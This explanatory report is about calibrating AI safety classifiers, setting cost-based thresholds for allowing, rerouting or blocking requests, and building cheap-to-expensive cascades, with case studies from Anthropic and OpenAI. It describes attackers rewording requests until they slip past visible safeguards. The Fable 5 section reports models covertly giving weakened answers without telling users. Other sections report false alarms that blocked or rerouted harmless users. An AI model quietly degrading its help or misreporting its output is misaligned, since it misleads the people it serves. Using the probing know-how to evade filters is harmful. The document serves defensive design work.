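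*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine openly available detectors on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. The lowest average calibration error for any detector was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Errors also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, so a company can't assume that a published figure applies to its own traffic. The study excluded commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

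*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four dedicated detectors on the same items from seven public benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half harmful and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. All six general-purpose models were overconfident.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logit of every score, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by one number called the temperature. Developers choose the temperature to fit a labelled sample. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, where the logit is 0. The best temperatures in Hu's tests ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At a temperature of 9.0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62.

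Dividing each logit by a temperature reduced the calibration error of the six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of their decisions, because Hu's threshold was 0.5 and dividing a logit by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items. The adjustment can change many decisions when the threshold is based on how harmful each kind of error is. For example, a score of 0.03 is below a threshold of 0.048, but Llama's temperature raises it to 0.40, which is above the threshold.

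*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that temperature scaling reduced overconfidence in Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Training the detectors to be robust to changes in wording improved their calibration about as much.

A detector can have a low calibration error and still perform poorly. OLMo had the lowest error of the five models that Hu ranked, 12.7%, but it also missed more harmful items than any of the others. The overall figure averages over harmless and harmful items, and the error can differ widely between them. OLMo's error was 6% on harmless items and 31% on harmful ones, while Llama's was 73% on harmless items and 3% on harmful ones.

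Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, the stated figures were better calibrated than the probabilities computed from the models' outputs. But the computed probabilities were better at ranking likely mistakes last. A company that wants to catch as much harm as possible within a limit on false alarms needs only a good ranking, since it can find the threshold by counting false alarms. It needs calibration to derive a threshold from the weights it gives to missed harm and false alarms, or to use one score with several sets of weights.

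The dedicated detectors all raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated on average. Two of them also missed many harmful items, 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were outside its policy.

### Choosing between two imperfect models

Hu gives a formula for comparing models when harm is rarer than in the benchmark:

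*R* = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of harmful items, λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the model's false-alarm and miss rates. These rates are 0.098 and 0.541 for OLMo, and 0.186 and 0.087 for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. If 5% of items are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.120 for OLMo. The table also includes OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which Hu tested for reference, and the option of no filter.

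| | Miss = 1 false alarm | Miss = 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.120 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.181 | 0.220 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| No filter | 0.050 | 0.500 |

OLMo does better than Qwen when missing a harmful item is as bad as blocking a harmless one, but Qwen does better when a miss is ten times as bad. They break even when a miss is about 3.7 times as bad. When the two mistakes are equally bad, a company would do better with no filter, because even OLMo blocks nearly a tenth of harmless items. gpt-4.1-mini does better than OLMo and Qwen whether a miss is equally bad or ten times as bad.

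The error rates are uncertain. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B only once, at mixed numerical precision, and treats the result as indicative. The models answered a multiple-choice question in which (A) meant flag and (B) meant don't flag. When Hu swapped the letters, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 tests, all with OLMo or Gemma-2-9B.

The switch from OLMo to Qwen under a different weighting of errors doesn't necessarily count against separation, because all the error rates come from a fixed threshold of 0.5. A company with access to Qwen's scores could keep Qwen and raise its threshold when false alarms matter more, instead of changing detectors. Hu published the scores for each item, so anyone can check whether Qwen would then beat OLMo under both weightings.

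### Correcting for rare harm

Half the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, while in a chatbot's traffic it might be 1 request in 10,000. A score that is calibrated on the benchmark is far too high for the traffic. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem and is simplest in odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

odds of harm in traffic = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in traffic / base-rate odds in the test data)

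A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the benchmark and 1 to 9,999 in the traffic, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. The next table gives the corrected probabilities for other scores and base rates.

| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | 1 in 20 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
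| 0.9 | 32% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.998 | 96% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 91% | 50% |

A company that considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should block at a true probability of 0.048, which here corresponds to a score of about 0.998. If it blocked at a score of 0.9 because it believed 90% of such requests were harmful, it would be treating a miss as about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison of OLMo and Qwen needs the same correction. If 5% of items are harmful and the scores are calibrated on the benchmark, the right threshold is 0.95 when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.66 when a miss is ten times as bad.

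Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it never changes a score of 0.5, which has to become 0.0001 in the last column. Developers have to subtract a constant from every logit, about 9.2 in this case. Platt scaling, an older method, fits both a multiplier and a constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as Platt scaling with the constant set to zero. So Hu's suggestion that a company can get calibrated thresholds by fitting a single temperature is too optimistic when harm is much rarer in traffic than in the data used to train or test the model.

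The correction also assumes that the benchmark and the traffic differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless content. But XSTest, one of the seven benchmarks, consists partly of harmless questions written to look harmful. Few ordinary requests look harmful in this way, so a smaller share of harmless requests may get high scores in real traffic, and a score of 0.9 may correspond to a probability above 0.09%. The company also has to know its base rate, and an estimate ten times too low makes the corrected probability about ten times too low.

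A balanced benchmark can't easily confirm that a detector is calibrated at scores this high. If a score of 0.998 is calibrated, the items that receive it include about one harmless item for every 500 harmful ones. Safety-Flag has only about 700 harmful items, so even if they all scored 0.998, a calibrated detector would be expected to give that score to only one or two harmless items.

Measuring calibration on real traffic has the opposite problem, because nearly all the items are easy. In the example from the start of this report, the detector flagged 1,095 of 1,000,000 requests, and 8.7% of the flags were correct. If it gave each flagged request a score of 0.9, it would overstate the risk tenfold, but this would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall calibration error because flagged requests are only about 0.1% of the traffic. A company should therefore check calibration among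 the scores near its threshold, where it affects what the pipeline does.

### Scores stuck at zero and one

A threshold of 0.998 is useful only if the detector can distinguish a request that should score 0.99 from one that should score 0.999. Some newer detectors, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, rarely make such fine distinctions in their scores.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning detector for text and images were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those extremes barely changes which items are flagged. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the detector kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items that it caught. Na's own competing detector, ResponseGuard, gives a score without reasoning and had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling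 reduced to 1.5%.

Na tested only one reasoning detector, but *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) had found the same problem in a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it was more accurate at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, catching 76.9% of harmful items but also flagging 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers tightened the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless items, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

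Chegini and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after each word and asked for a verdict. In one case, the probability the model assigned to a safe message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. Once the model has written an argument that a message is unsafe, the word "unsafe" is almost certain to follow. The final score then reflects how well the verdict fits the argument, so a bad argument can lead to as confident a verdict as a good one.

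Recalibration can bring such scores closer to the true probabilities. If 80% of the items scored 1 are harmful, a developer can relabel that score as 0.8, but this doesn't identify the 20% that are harmless. More information can help separate them. Combining the scores from the two modes kept the accuracy of reasoning and recovered much of the recall at low false-positive rates. Averaging several runs of GPT-4o helped the phishing filter in the previous section for a similar reason.

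### Probability and severity

Some commercial scores measure only how bad a harm would be, which a probability of harm doesn't show. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines a severity level by the consequences of showing the content. Text receives a level from 0 to 7, which developers can reduce to four steps, while images always use the four steps. In the violence category, "Some people just need to be slapped" is an example of level 3, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives is one of level 7.

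The level measures how severe the content is, so a 3 doesn't mean a three-in-seven chance that the remark is violent. A reader could be certain of the remark's meaning and still rate it 3. When a customer lowers the threshold from medium to low, the filter starts blocking milder content, such as what Microsoft describes as mild depictions in fiction. The scale has no separate way to record doubt, so if a message is probably a joke but has a 10% chance of being a real bomb threat, one number has to represent both possibilities.

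The cost rule multiplies probability by severity, so it needs both. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models, describes a separate score for each. In one sample result, a blocked response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. Google notes that content can score high on one and low on the other.

By default, Google's programming interface uses both probability and severity scores, and its "medium and above" setting blocks a response if either score is at least medium. (The settings in Google's web console use only probability.) This either-or rule differs from multiplying probability by severity to get the expected harm. A 1% chance of a harm as bad as 10,000 false alarms has an expected harm equal to 100 false alarms, while a 90% chance of a harm as bad as 10 false alarms has an expected harm equal to 9. The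 either-or rule would block both, and would still block the first if its probability fell to one in a million. To multiply, a company would also have to decide how much worse each severity level is than the one below it, since a severity score of 0.8 need not be twice as bad as 0.4.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard detectors classify content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a label that is neither a probability nor a severity level. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Treating "controversial" as a score of about 0.5 would be a mistake, because a message's meaning can be clear even when each company has to decide whether to allow it.

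Which mode scores better depends on who labeled the benchmark. On one Chinese benchmark, the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 64.8 in strict mode and 73.4 in loose mode, on a measure that combines precision and recall. On another, it scored 84.3 in strict mode and 73.0 in loose mode. The Qwen3Guard report's average uses the better mode for each benchmark. A company would have to choose a mode before knowing how anyone would label its traffic, so it should expect somewhat worse results than that average.

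### What training has already decided

A score is calibrated only relative to a set of labels. If the padlock question's score of 0.42 is calibrated, raters would apply the label to about 42% of examples with that score. It doesn't follow that 42% of the people who ask the question are burglars, because the raters who labelled the training examples couldn't see who was asking. The cost rule depends on how much harm an answer is likely to do, and the labels are only a rough substitute for that.

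Testing for calibration won't reveal this gap, because the test uses the same kind of labels. Two detectors could be perfectly calibrated and still give the padlock question very different scores if one company's policy forbids lock-picking advice and the other's allows it. Researchers also choose how to handle doubtful cases. One of the sources for Safety-Flag rates statements from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the statements rated 3. This makes the labels cleaner, but the results then give little evidence about borderline statements, where a probability would be most useful.

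Decision-focused learning deliberately gives up the separation between estimating a probability and choosing an action. Ordinary training rewards a detector for accurate probabilities across the whole range. But with a threshold of 0.048, a request gets the same action whether it scores 0.6 or 0.9, and a different one if it scores 0.07 instead of 0.03. Decision-focused learning applies the decision rule during training and penalises the detector according to how harmful the resulting actions are. Most small changes in a score don't change any action, so developers replace the sharp threshold with a smooth approximation that lets the training algorithm calculate which way to adjust the detector.

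Training for particular costs can help a small detector that can't be accurate everywhere. In the example with two features, training for a miss four times as bad as a false alarm would lead to the rule 4*x*₁ > *x*₂, which the detector trained for equal costs could never reach. But a change in costs may require retraining, and the scores may be poor estimates far from the threshold. A company with one product and stable costs may accept these drawbacks. A supplier whose customers have different costs has more reason to want something close to an omnipredictor.

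The action that a score triggers can shape how a classifier is trained, as Anthropic's probes for Claude show. The probes produce a new score with each token (a word or part of a word) Claude writes, and one flag stops the rest of the answer. But each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. That score is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of how the exchange will end, but it is a poor basis for blocking because nothing harmful has appeared yet.

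The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each position in the answer. If *z* is the probe's logit at a position, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of that position is

exp(*z*) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

Positions where the probe is confident of harm get most of the weight, and positions that look harmless get almost none. The probe can therefore give the opening paragraph a low score without a penalty, even if the answer later turns harmful. But the penalty is severe if the probe is confident of harm in a harmless exchange.

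For example, suppose a harmless answer has 100 positions, and the logit is −4 (a score of about 0.02) at 99 of them and 2 (a score of about 0.88) at one. In the pipeline, that one high score could cut off the whole answer. With equal weights, the average loss is only about 0.04, because the high loss at that position is averaged with 99 low ones. With the new weights, it is about 1.71, more than 40 times as much.

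In Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks, probes trained with both the weighting and the averaging let through fewer attacks than probes trained with either alone or with neither. The researchers compared them at thresholds set so that each probe refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They use "calibrating" to mean choosing a threshold that produces a given refusal rate, which doesn't turn the scores into probabilities. Another team could use the same probe with a lower threshold for silent logging, where a false alarm interrupts nobody, but the scores would still come from training designed for blocking.

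## Choosing between allowing, logging, warning, rerouting and blocking

So far the cost rule has covered two actions, allowing a request and blocking it. Most pipelines can also log, warn or reroute. Each action burdens harmless users to a different degree and stops a different share of the harm, so a company that uses several actions needs several thresholds.

### What each action does

| Action | What the user sees | Cost to a harmless user | Effect on a harmful request | Undoing a mistake | What a person probing the filter learns |
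|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The full answer | None | None | Impossible once the user has read the answer | This wording gets through |
| Log | The full answer | Some privacy | None at first, but the company can act later | The company can delete the record | Nothing directly |
| Warn | The full answer and a notice | A moment's annoyance | Deters some users | The user ignores the notice | This wording triggers the detector |
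| Reroute | An answer from another model | A worse or different answer | Removes the help that only the first model could give | The user rephrases or switches back | The same, if there is a notice |
| Block | A refusal | The whole answer | Removes all of this chatbot's help | The user rephrases or complains | This wording exceeds the threshold |

A false alarm is usually easier to undo than a miss. If a system wrongly refuses to tell someone how to open the padlock on their own shed, they can rephrase the question, but the company can't take back instructions that a burglar has already read. Logging lets the company act later, for example by suspending the account, if further messages make the user's purpose clearer.

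Even a block only prevents this chatbot from helping. The user can try a competitor's model or keep rewording the request until it scores below the threshold.

A block can also do more harm late in a task, because stopping a model after hours of programming may waste all that work. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI warned that false alarms could slow, pause or stop long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Long tasks also give a detector more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless step had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 63% of harmless 1,000-step tasks would have at least one false alarm.

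When the detector flags something Astra is about to do, ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may ask the user to review it. If Astra is being used through the API, the task stops instead. A review can catch a model that is exceeding its instructions, but it does little against malicious users, who will approve the step.

A system can also delay its response, as OpenAI sometimes does. For certain cybersecurity and biology requests to GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows a message saying that extra safety checks may take time and offers a retry on a faster, less capable model. Users with harmless requests can then choose to wait or accept a weaker answer.

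### Thresholds for three actions

The earlier examples gave a miss a cost of 100 and a wrongly blocked request a cost of 5. Now suppose the company adds a fallback model. Its answers are slightly worse, which costs a harmless user 1. It is also much less useful to a criminal, so the harm from a harmful request falls from 100 to 10. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected costs are:

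- **Allow:** 100*p*
- **Reroute:** 10*p* + (1 − *p*)
- **Block:** 5(1 − *p*)

Allowing and rerouting have the same expected loss when 100*p* = 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/91, or about 0.011. Rerouting and blocking have the same expected loss when 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 4/14, or about 0.286. The pipeline should therefore allow requests with *p* below 0.011, reroute those between 0.011 and 0.286, and block the rest.

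| Probability of harm | Allow | Reroute | Block | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.05 | 4.98 | Allow |
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.45 | 4.75 | Reroute |
| 20% | 20.00 | 2.80 | 4.00 | Reroute |
| 50% | 50.00 | 5.50 | 2.50 | Block |

With only two actions, the threshold was 0.048. Requests that score between 0.011 and 0.286 now get a weaker answer from the fallback. Requests in that range used to get a full answer if they scored below 0.048 and no answer if they scored above it.

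The next table applies both rules to 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, using the original detector and the same bell curves. It assumes the company can turn scores into true probabilities. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| | Allow or block | Allow, reroute or block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests allowed | 14.6 | 8.5 |
| Harmful requests rerouted | – | 18.4 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 85.4 | 73.1 |
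| Harmless requests rerouted | – | 368 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 117 | 19 |
| Total cost | about 2,040 | about 1,500 |

The fallback reduces the total cost by about a quarter and leaves far fewer harmless requests unanswered. But the pipeline now interferes with 387 harmless requests instead of 117, so a company that counted only false alarms would think the new rule was worse.

Rerouting is worthwhile only if harmless users don't mind it too much. Call its cost to a harmless user *r*. In terms of the odds of harm, *p* / (1 − *p*), rerouting is cheaper than allowing above *r* / 90 and cheaper than blocking below (5 − *r*) / 10. These limits leave room for rerouting only if

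*r* / 90 < (5 − *r*) / 10

which simplifies to *r* < 4.5. At 4.5 or more, the company can drop the fallback and return to the single threshold of 0.048.

To see why the limit is below 5, suppose a pipeline randomly blocks nine in ten flagged requests and allows the rest. Its average loss is 10 for a harmful request and 4.5 for a harmless one, the same as the fallback's when *r* is 4.5. A random mixture of allowing and blocking can never have a lower average loss than the better of the two, so a fallback that only matches the mixture adds nothing.

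Rerouting is also not worth using if the fallback model is too helpful to criminals. With *r* at 1, the fallback has to reduce the harm from 100 to below 80. A company that replaces its fallback with a better model should therefore check that rerouting still prevents enough harm.

A safety system can map findings to actions in a table that staff edit separately from the detector. Cisco's *Actions matrix*, the documentation for a security product, describes a default table that blocks high-severity findings, warns about medium ones and logs low ones. Customers can override these defaults and set different actions for prompts and responses. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a log-only mode, much like Microsoft's "annotate only", which lets customers count false alarms before they turn on blocking.

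### How much a warning has to achieve

A warning prevents harm only if it changes what people do. Evidence from web browsers suggests that some warnings do this much more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate but only 23% of malware warnings. Those warnings protected the person reading them, while a chatbot's warning may have to stop that person from harming others.

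*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a Twitter experiment with a prompt that asked users to reconsider a post when a detector flagged it as offensive. Users who saw the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group.

If a chatbot's warning also prevented 6% of the harm, answering a harmful request with a warning would carry a loss of 94 instead of 100. In the three-action example, the warning would then be the best action for some requests only if showing it to a harmless user caused a loss below 0.067, a fifteenth of the loss from giving that user a weaker answer. If the loss were larger, rerouting would become worthwhile at a lower probability of harm than the warning. If the warning prevented half the harm, the loss to a harmless user could be as high as 0.56.

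Warnings may be less likely to deter someone planning a burglary than someone typing an angry tweet. A company that wants to rely on warnings should therefore test them on its own users, by showing them to a random half of those flagged and comparing what the two groups do next.

### Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Under the three-action rule, the action depends on the probability of harm, but under Anthropic's published rules for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it depends on the subject of the request. Those rules have no milder action for a request that barely exceeds the threshold. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* with the billing rules in its developer documentation.

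| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Charged if refused before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Frontier model development, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | No check | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |

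The choice of fallback model matters because a model can be safe enough in one subject and too capable in another. Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Opus 5.5 can't, but Opus 5's own classifiers send cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. The fallback model has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse.

Anthropic treats attempts to extract Claude's reasoning as distillation, which means using one model's output to train another, and blocks them outright. A request to repeat the reasoning word for word triggers the block, but a user can still ask Claude to explain an answer. Blocking may make sense here because harmless users lose little, since they can ask for an explanation instead, while even an older model's reasoning could be useful to a competitor.

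After the system switches models, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. As with Fable 5, users can turn off automatic switching and choose whether to edit a flagged message or send it to a weaker model. The classifiers also check files, search results and memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so a false alarm can affect more than one answer. If each weaker answer counts as a loss of 1 for a harmless user, and the user doesn't switch back for five messages, the false alarm counts as a loss of 5, the same as a block. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back.

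If a developer has set up a fallback on the API and a conversation has switched to it, the service sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the developer doesn't keep paying for attempts that would probably fail. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the refusal instead, so a developer who planned to reroute a request may end up blocking it at busy times.

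Anthropic also uses billing to discourage probing. It normally doesn't charge for a request that a classifier blocks before Claude writes anything, but it does charge in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings in these areas has to pay for each attempt.

Limiting the charges to these categories protects some harmless users. But when harm is rare, most flags can be mistakes even at a low false positive rate, so harmless users may still pay most of the charges. Anthropic would need to know each classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, to determine who pays.

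### Visible and silent safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it notified users when it sent a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model. Fable 5 itself answered requests about frontier AI development, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful without telling users. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety document published with it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

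AI researchers began objecting within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within days, Anthropic apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. These requests now go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted Anthropic's reason for making its safeguards silent: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". An attacker who sees when a safeguard triggers can change a few words, try again and learn which versions get through. The classifier then has to catch many similar wordings, so it also catches more harmless requests. Anthropic said that silent safeguards could be narrower, which would let it release the model quickly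 with very few false positives.

When the classifier is wrong, a silent intervention can do more damage than a visible one. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe it, spend days on a bad design and conclude that the idea doesn't work. Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the company doesn't receive the complaints it needs to find false alarms. Silent interventions also harm users whose requests were never flagged, because they can't tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or deliberate.

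Suppose a hidden bad answer hurts a harmless user 20 times as much as a visible fallback does. If both prevented the same harm, hidden bad answers would be better only if they affected fewer than a twentieth as many harmless users. That is possible if the classifier that triggers them is much narrower, but the comparison leaves out the damage to everyone else's trust.

Silence also gives less protection than it seems to, because Anthropic had published the policy. Competitors knew to check for it and could compare Fable's answers with those of other models. This takes longer than reading a notice, but a company that can pay to train a frontier model could probably afford it.

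Anthropic was right to reverse the policy. Silent logging can help a company study attacks without misleading anyone about the quality of an answer. A company can also tell users that it rerouted or blocked a request while keeping the score and threshold private. Telling them gives attackers some information, but harmless users at least know to look elsewhere.

Even when the action is visible, people can still disagree about whether Anthropic should restrict these requests at all. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which would increase its power over the field.

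OpenAI had also started rerouting some requests before all its products could show a notice. In early 2026, it sent Codex requests that looked like a cybersecurity risk to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line tool showed when this happened, although API logs included the name of the model that answered. The company promised notices in its other products within days. OpenAI now tells users of its cybersecurity programme to expect a message or an error when its systems block, slow or reroute a request.

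### Rerouting people in distress

OpenAI has also used rerouting to give users more careful answers in conversations about mental health. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to think before answering. It would do this whichever model the user had chosen.

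Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category. He explained that the router worked on one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notice. One user's tests suggested that the router also rerouted harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona. Some users found the rerouting patronising.

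This result is unsurprising under the cost rule. If OpenAI assigned a cost of only 0.1 to giving a harmless user a different model, the earlier formula would put the rerouting threshold at about 0.001, and nearly everyone just above it would be harmless. The dispute was therefore partly about how bad rerouting is for these users. A user attached to one model's manner could find a sudden change of tone upsetting, even if the new answer was more careful.

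OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 reported that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled signs of distress as well as the slower reasoning model. The router began sending conversations with these signs to GPT-5 Instant instead when users had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI describes a different approach in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). It trained its models to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, which ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious risk. The article doesn't mention the router, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses one for distress.

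In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model still failed. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. If that holds outside the tests, this approach disrupts harmless users less than switching them to another model. However, the model now makes part of the decision itself, so outsiders can't see a separate switch to count or challenge.

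### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI also predicts whether each ChatGPT user is under 18. This prediction applies to the whole account, so one mistake can affect every conversation until someone corrects it.

OpenAI's age prediction system began rolling out in January 2026. It uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the person is active and the age they gave. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it isn't confident of someone's age or has incomplete information. Since August, accounts that the system estimates belong to teenagers have gone into ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI describes in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version limits content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, but users can still study and ask ordinary questions.

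Choosing the teen version when in doubt means treating it as worse to mistake a teenager for an adult than the reverse. If it were four times as bad, the threshold that minimizes expected harm would be 0.2. An account with a 30% chance of belonging to a teenager would then get the teen version, even though 70% of such accounts belong to adults. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the actual threshold.

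Adults mistaken for teens can undo the mistake, but they have to give up some privacy. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, when a new prediction moves an adult to the teen version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, checks a selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age.

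TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had placed some adults in teen mode, and that frustrated users saw verification as an invasion of privacy. A false alarm forces these users to choose between the restrictions and the age check, so the harm to them is whichever they mind less.

The system may also miss many teenagers. In October 2026, testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never moved to the teen version, even after many days of repeated testing. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of accounts, and test accounts may lack the usage patterns of a real teenager's account. Still, a user's statement that they are 13 is strong evidence of their age,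 and it should have been enough to move the accounts if OpenAI's pipeline applied the default that the company announced in January.

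## Combining cheap and expensive checks in a cascade

A large language model can often judge a message better than a small detector, but running it on every message is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of a chatbot if the checking model is about as capable as the one answering. Many pipelines therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on every message and passes only some of them to an expensive check.

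### The two-threshold rule

The score from the cheap check determines what happens next:

- At or below a lower threshold, the pipeline allows the message.
- At or above an upper threshold, it acts at once, for example by blocking the message.
- Between the two, it runs the expensive check and follows that result.

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the padlock question that scored 0.42 would go to a larger model, which might detect that the user had mentioned losing a key earlier in the conversation.

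The cascade comes from computer vision. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones used one to find objects such as faces in photographs, in work that Kramár and colleagues call foundational. Very few patches of a photograph contain a face, so a very fast test could reject most patches and leave the slower tests for the rest. Harmful messages are similarly rare in a chatbot's traffic.

The cost rule can set both thresholds, because escalating is one more action with its own expected cost. Suppose again that a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5. The expensive check catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Running it once costs 0.05, a hundredth of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected costs are:

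- **Allow:** 100*p*
- **Escalate:** 0.05 + 5*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)
- **Block:** 5(1 − *p*)

The cheapest action is to allow content when *p* is below about 0.001, block it when *p* is above about 0.49, and escalate it in between. Without the expensive check, the company would have a single threshold of 0.048.

The band between the thresholds narrows as the check gets more expensive. If each run cost 1 instead of 0.05, the band would extend from 0.011 to 0.40. At a cost of about 4.5, the band would disappear, because running the check would cost almost as much as wrongly blocking someone.

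### Why the cheap check can raise many false alarms

When a check only escalates requests to another check, a false alarm uses a little computing time and may make the user wait, but the user still gets an answer. The company can therefore set the lower threshold at a point where most flagged requests are harmless, which makes even a weak detector useful.

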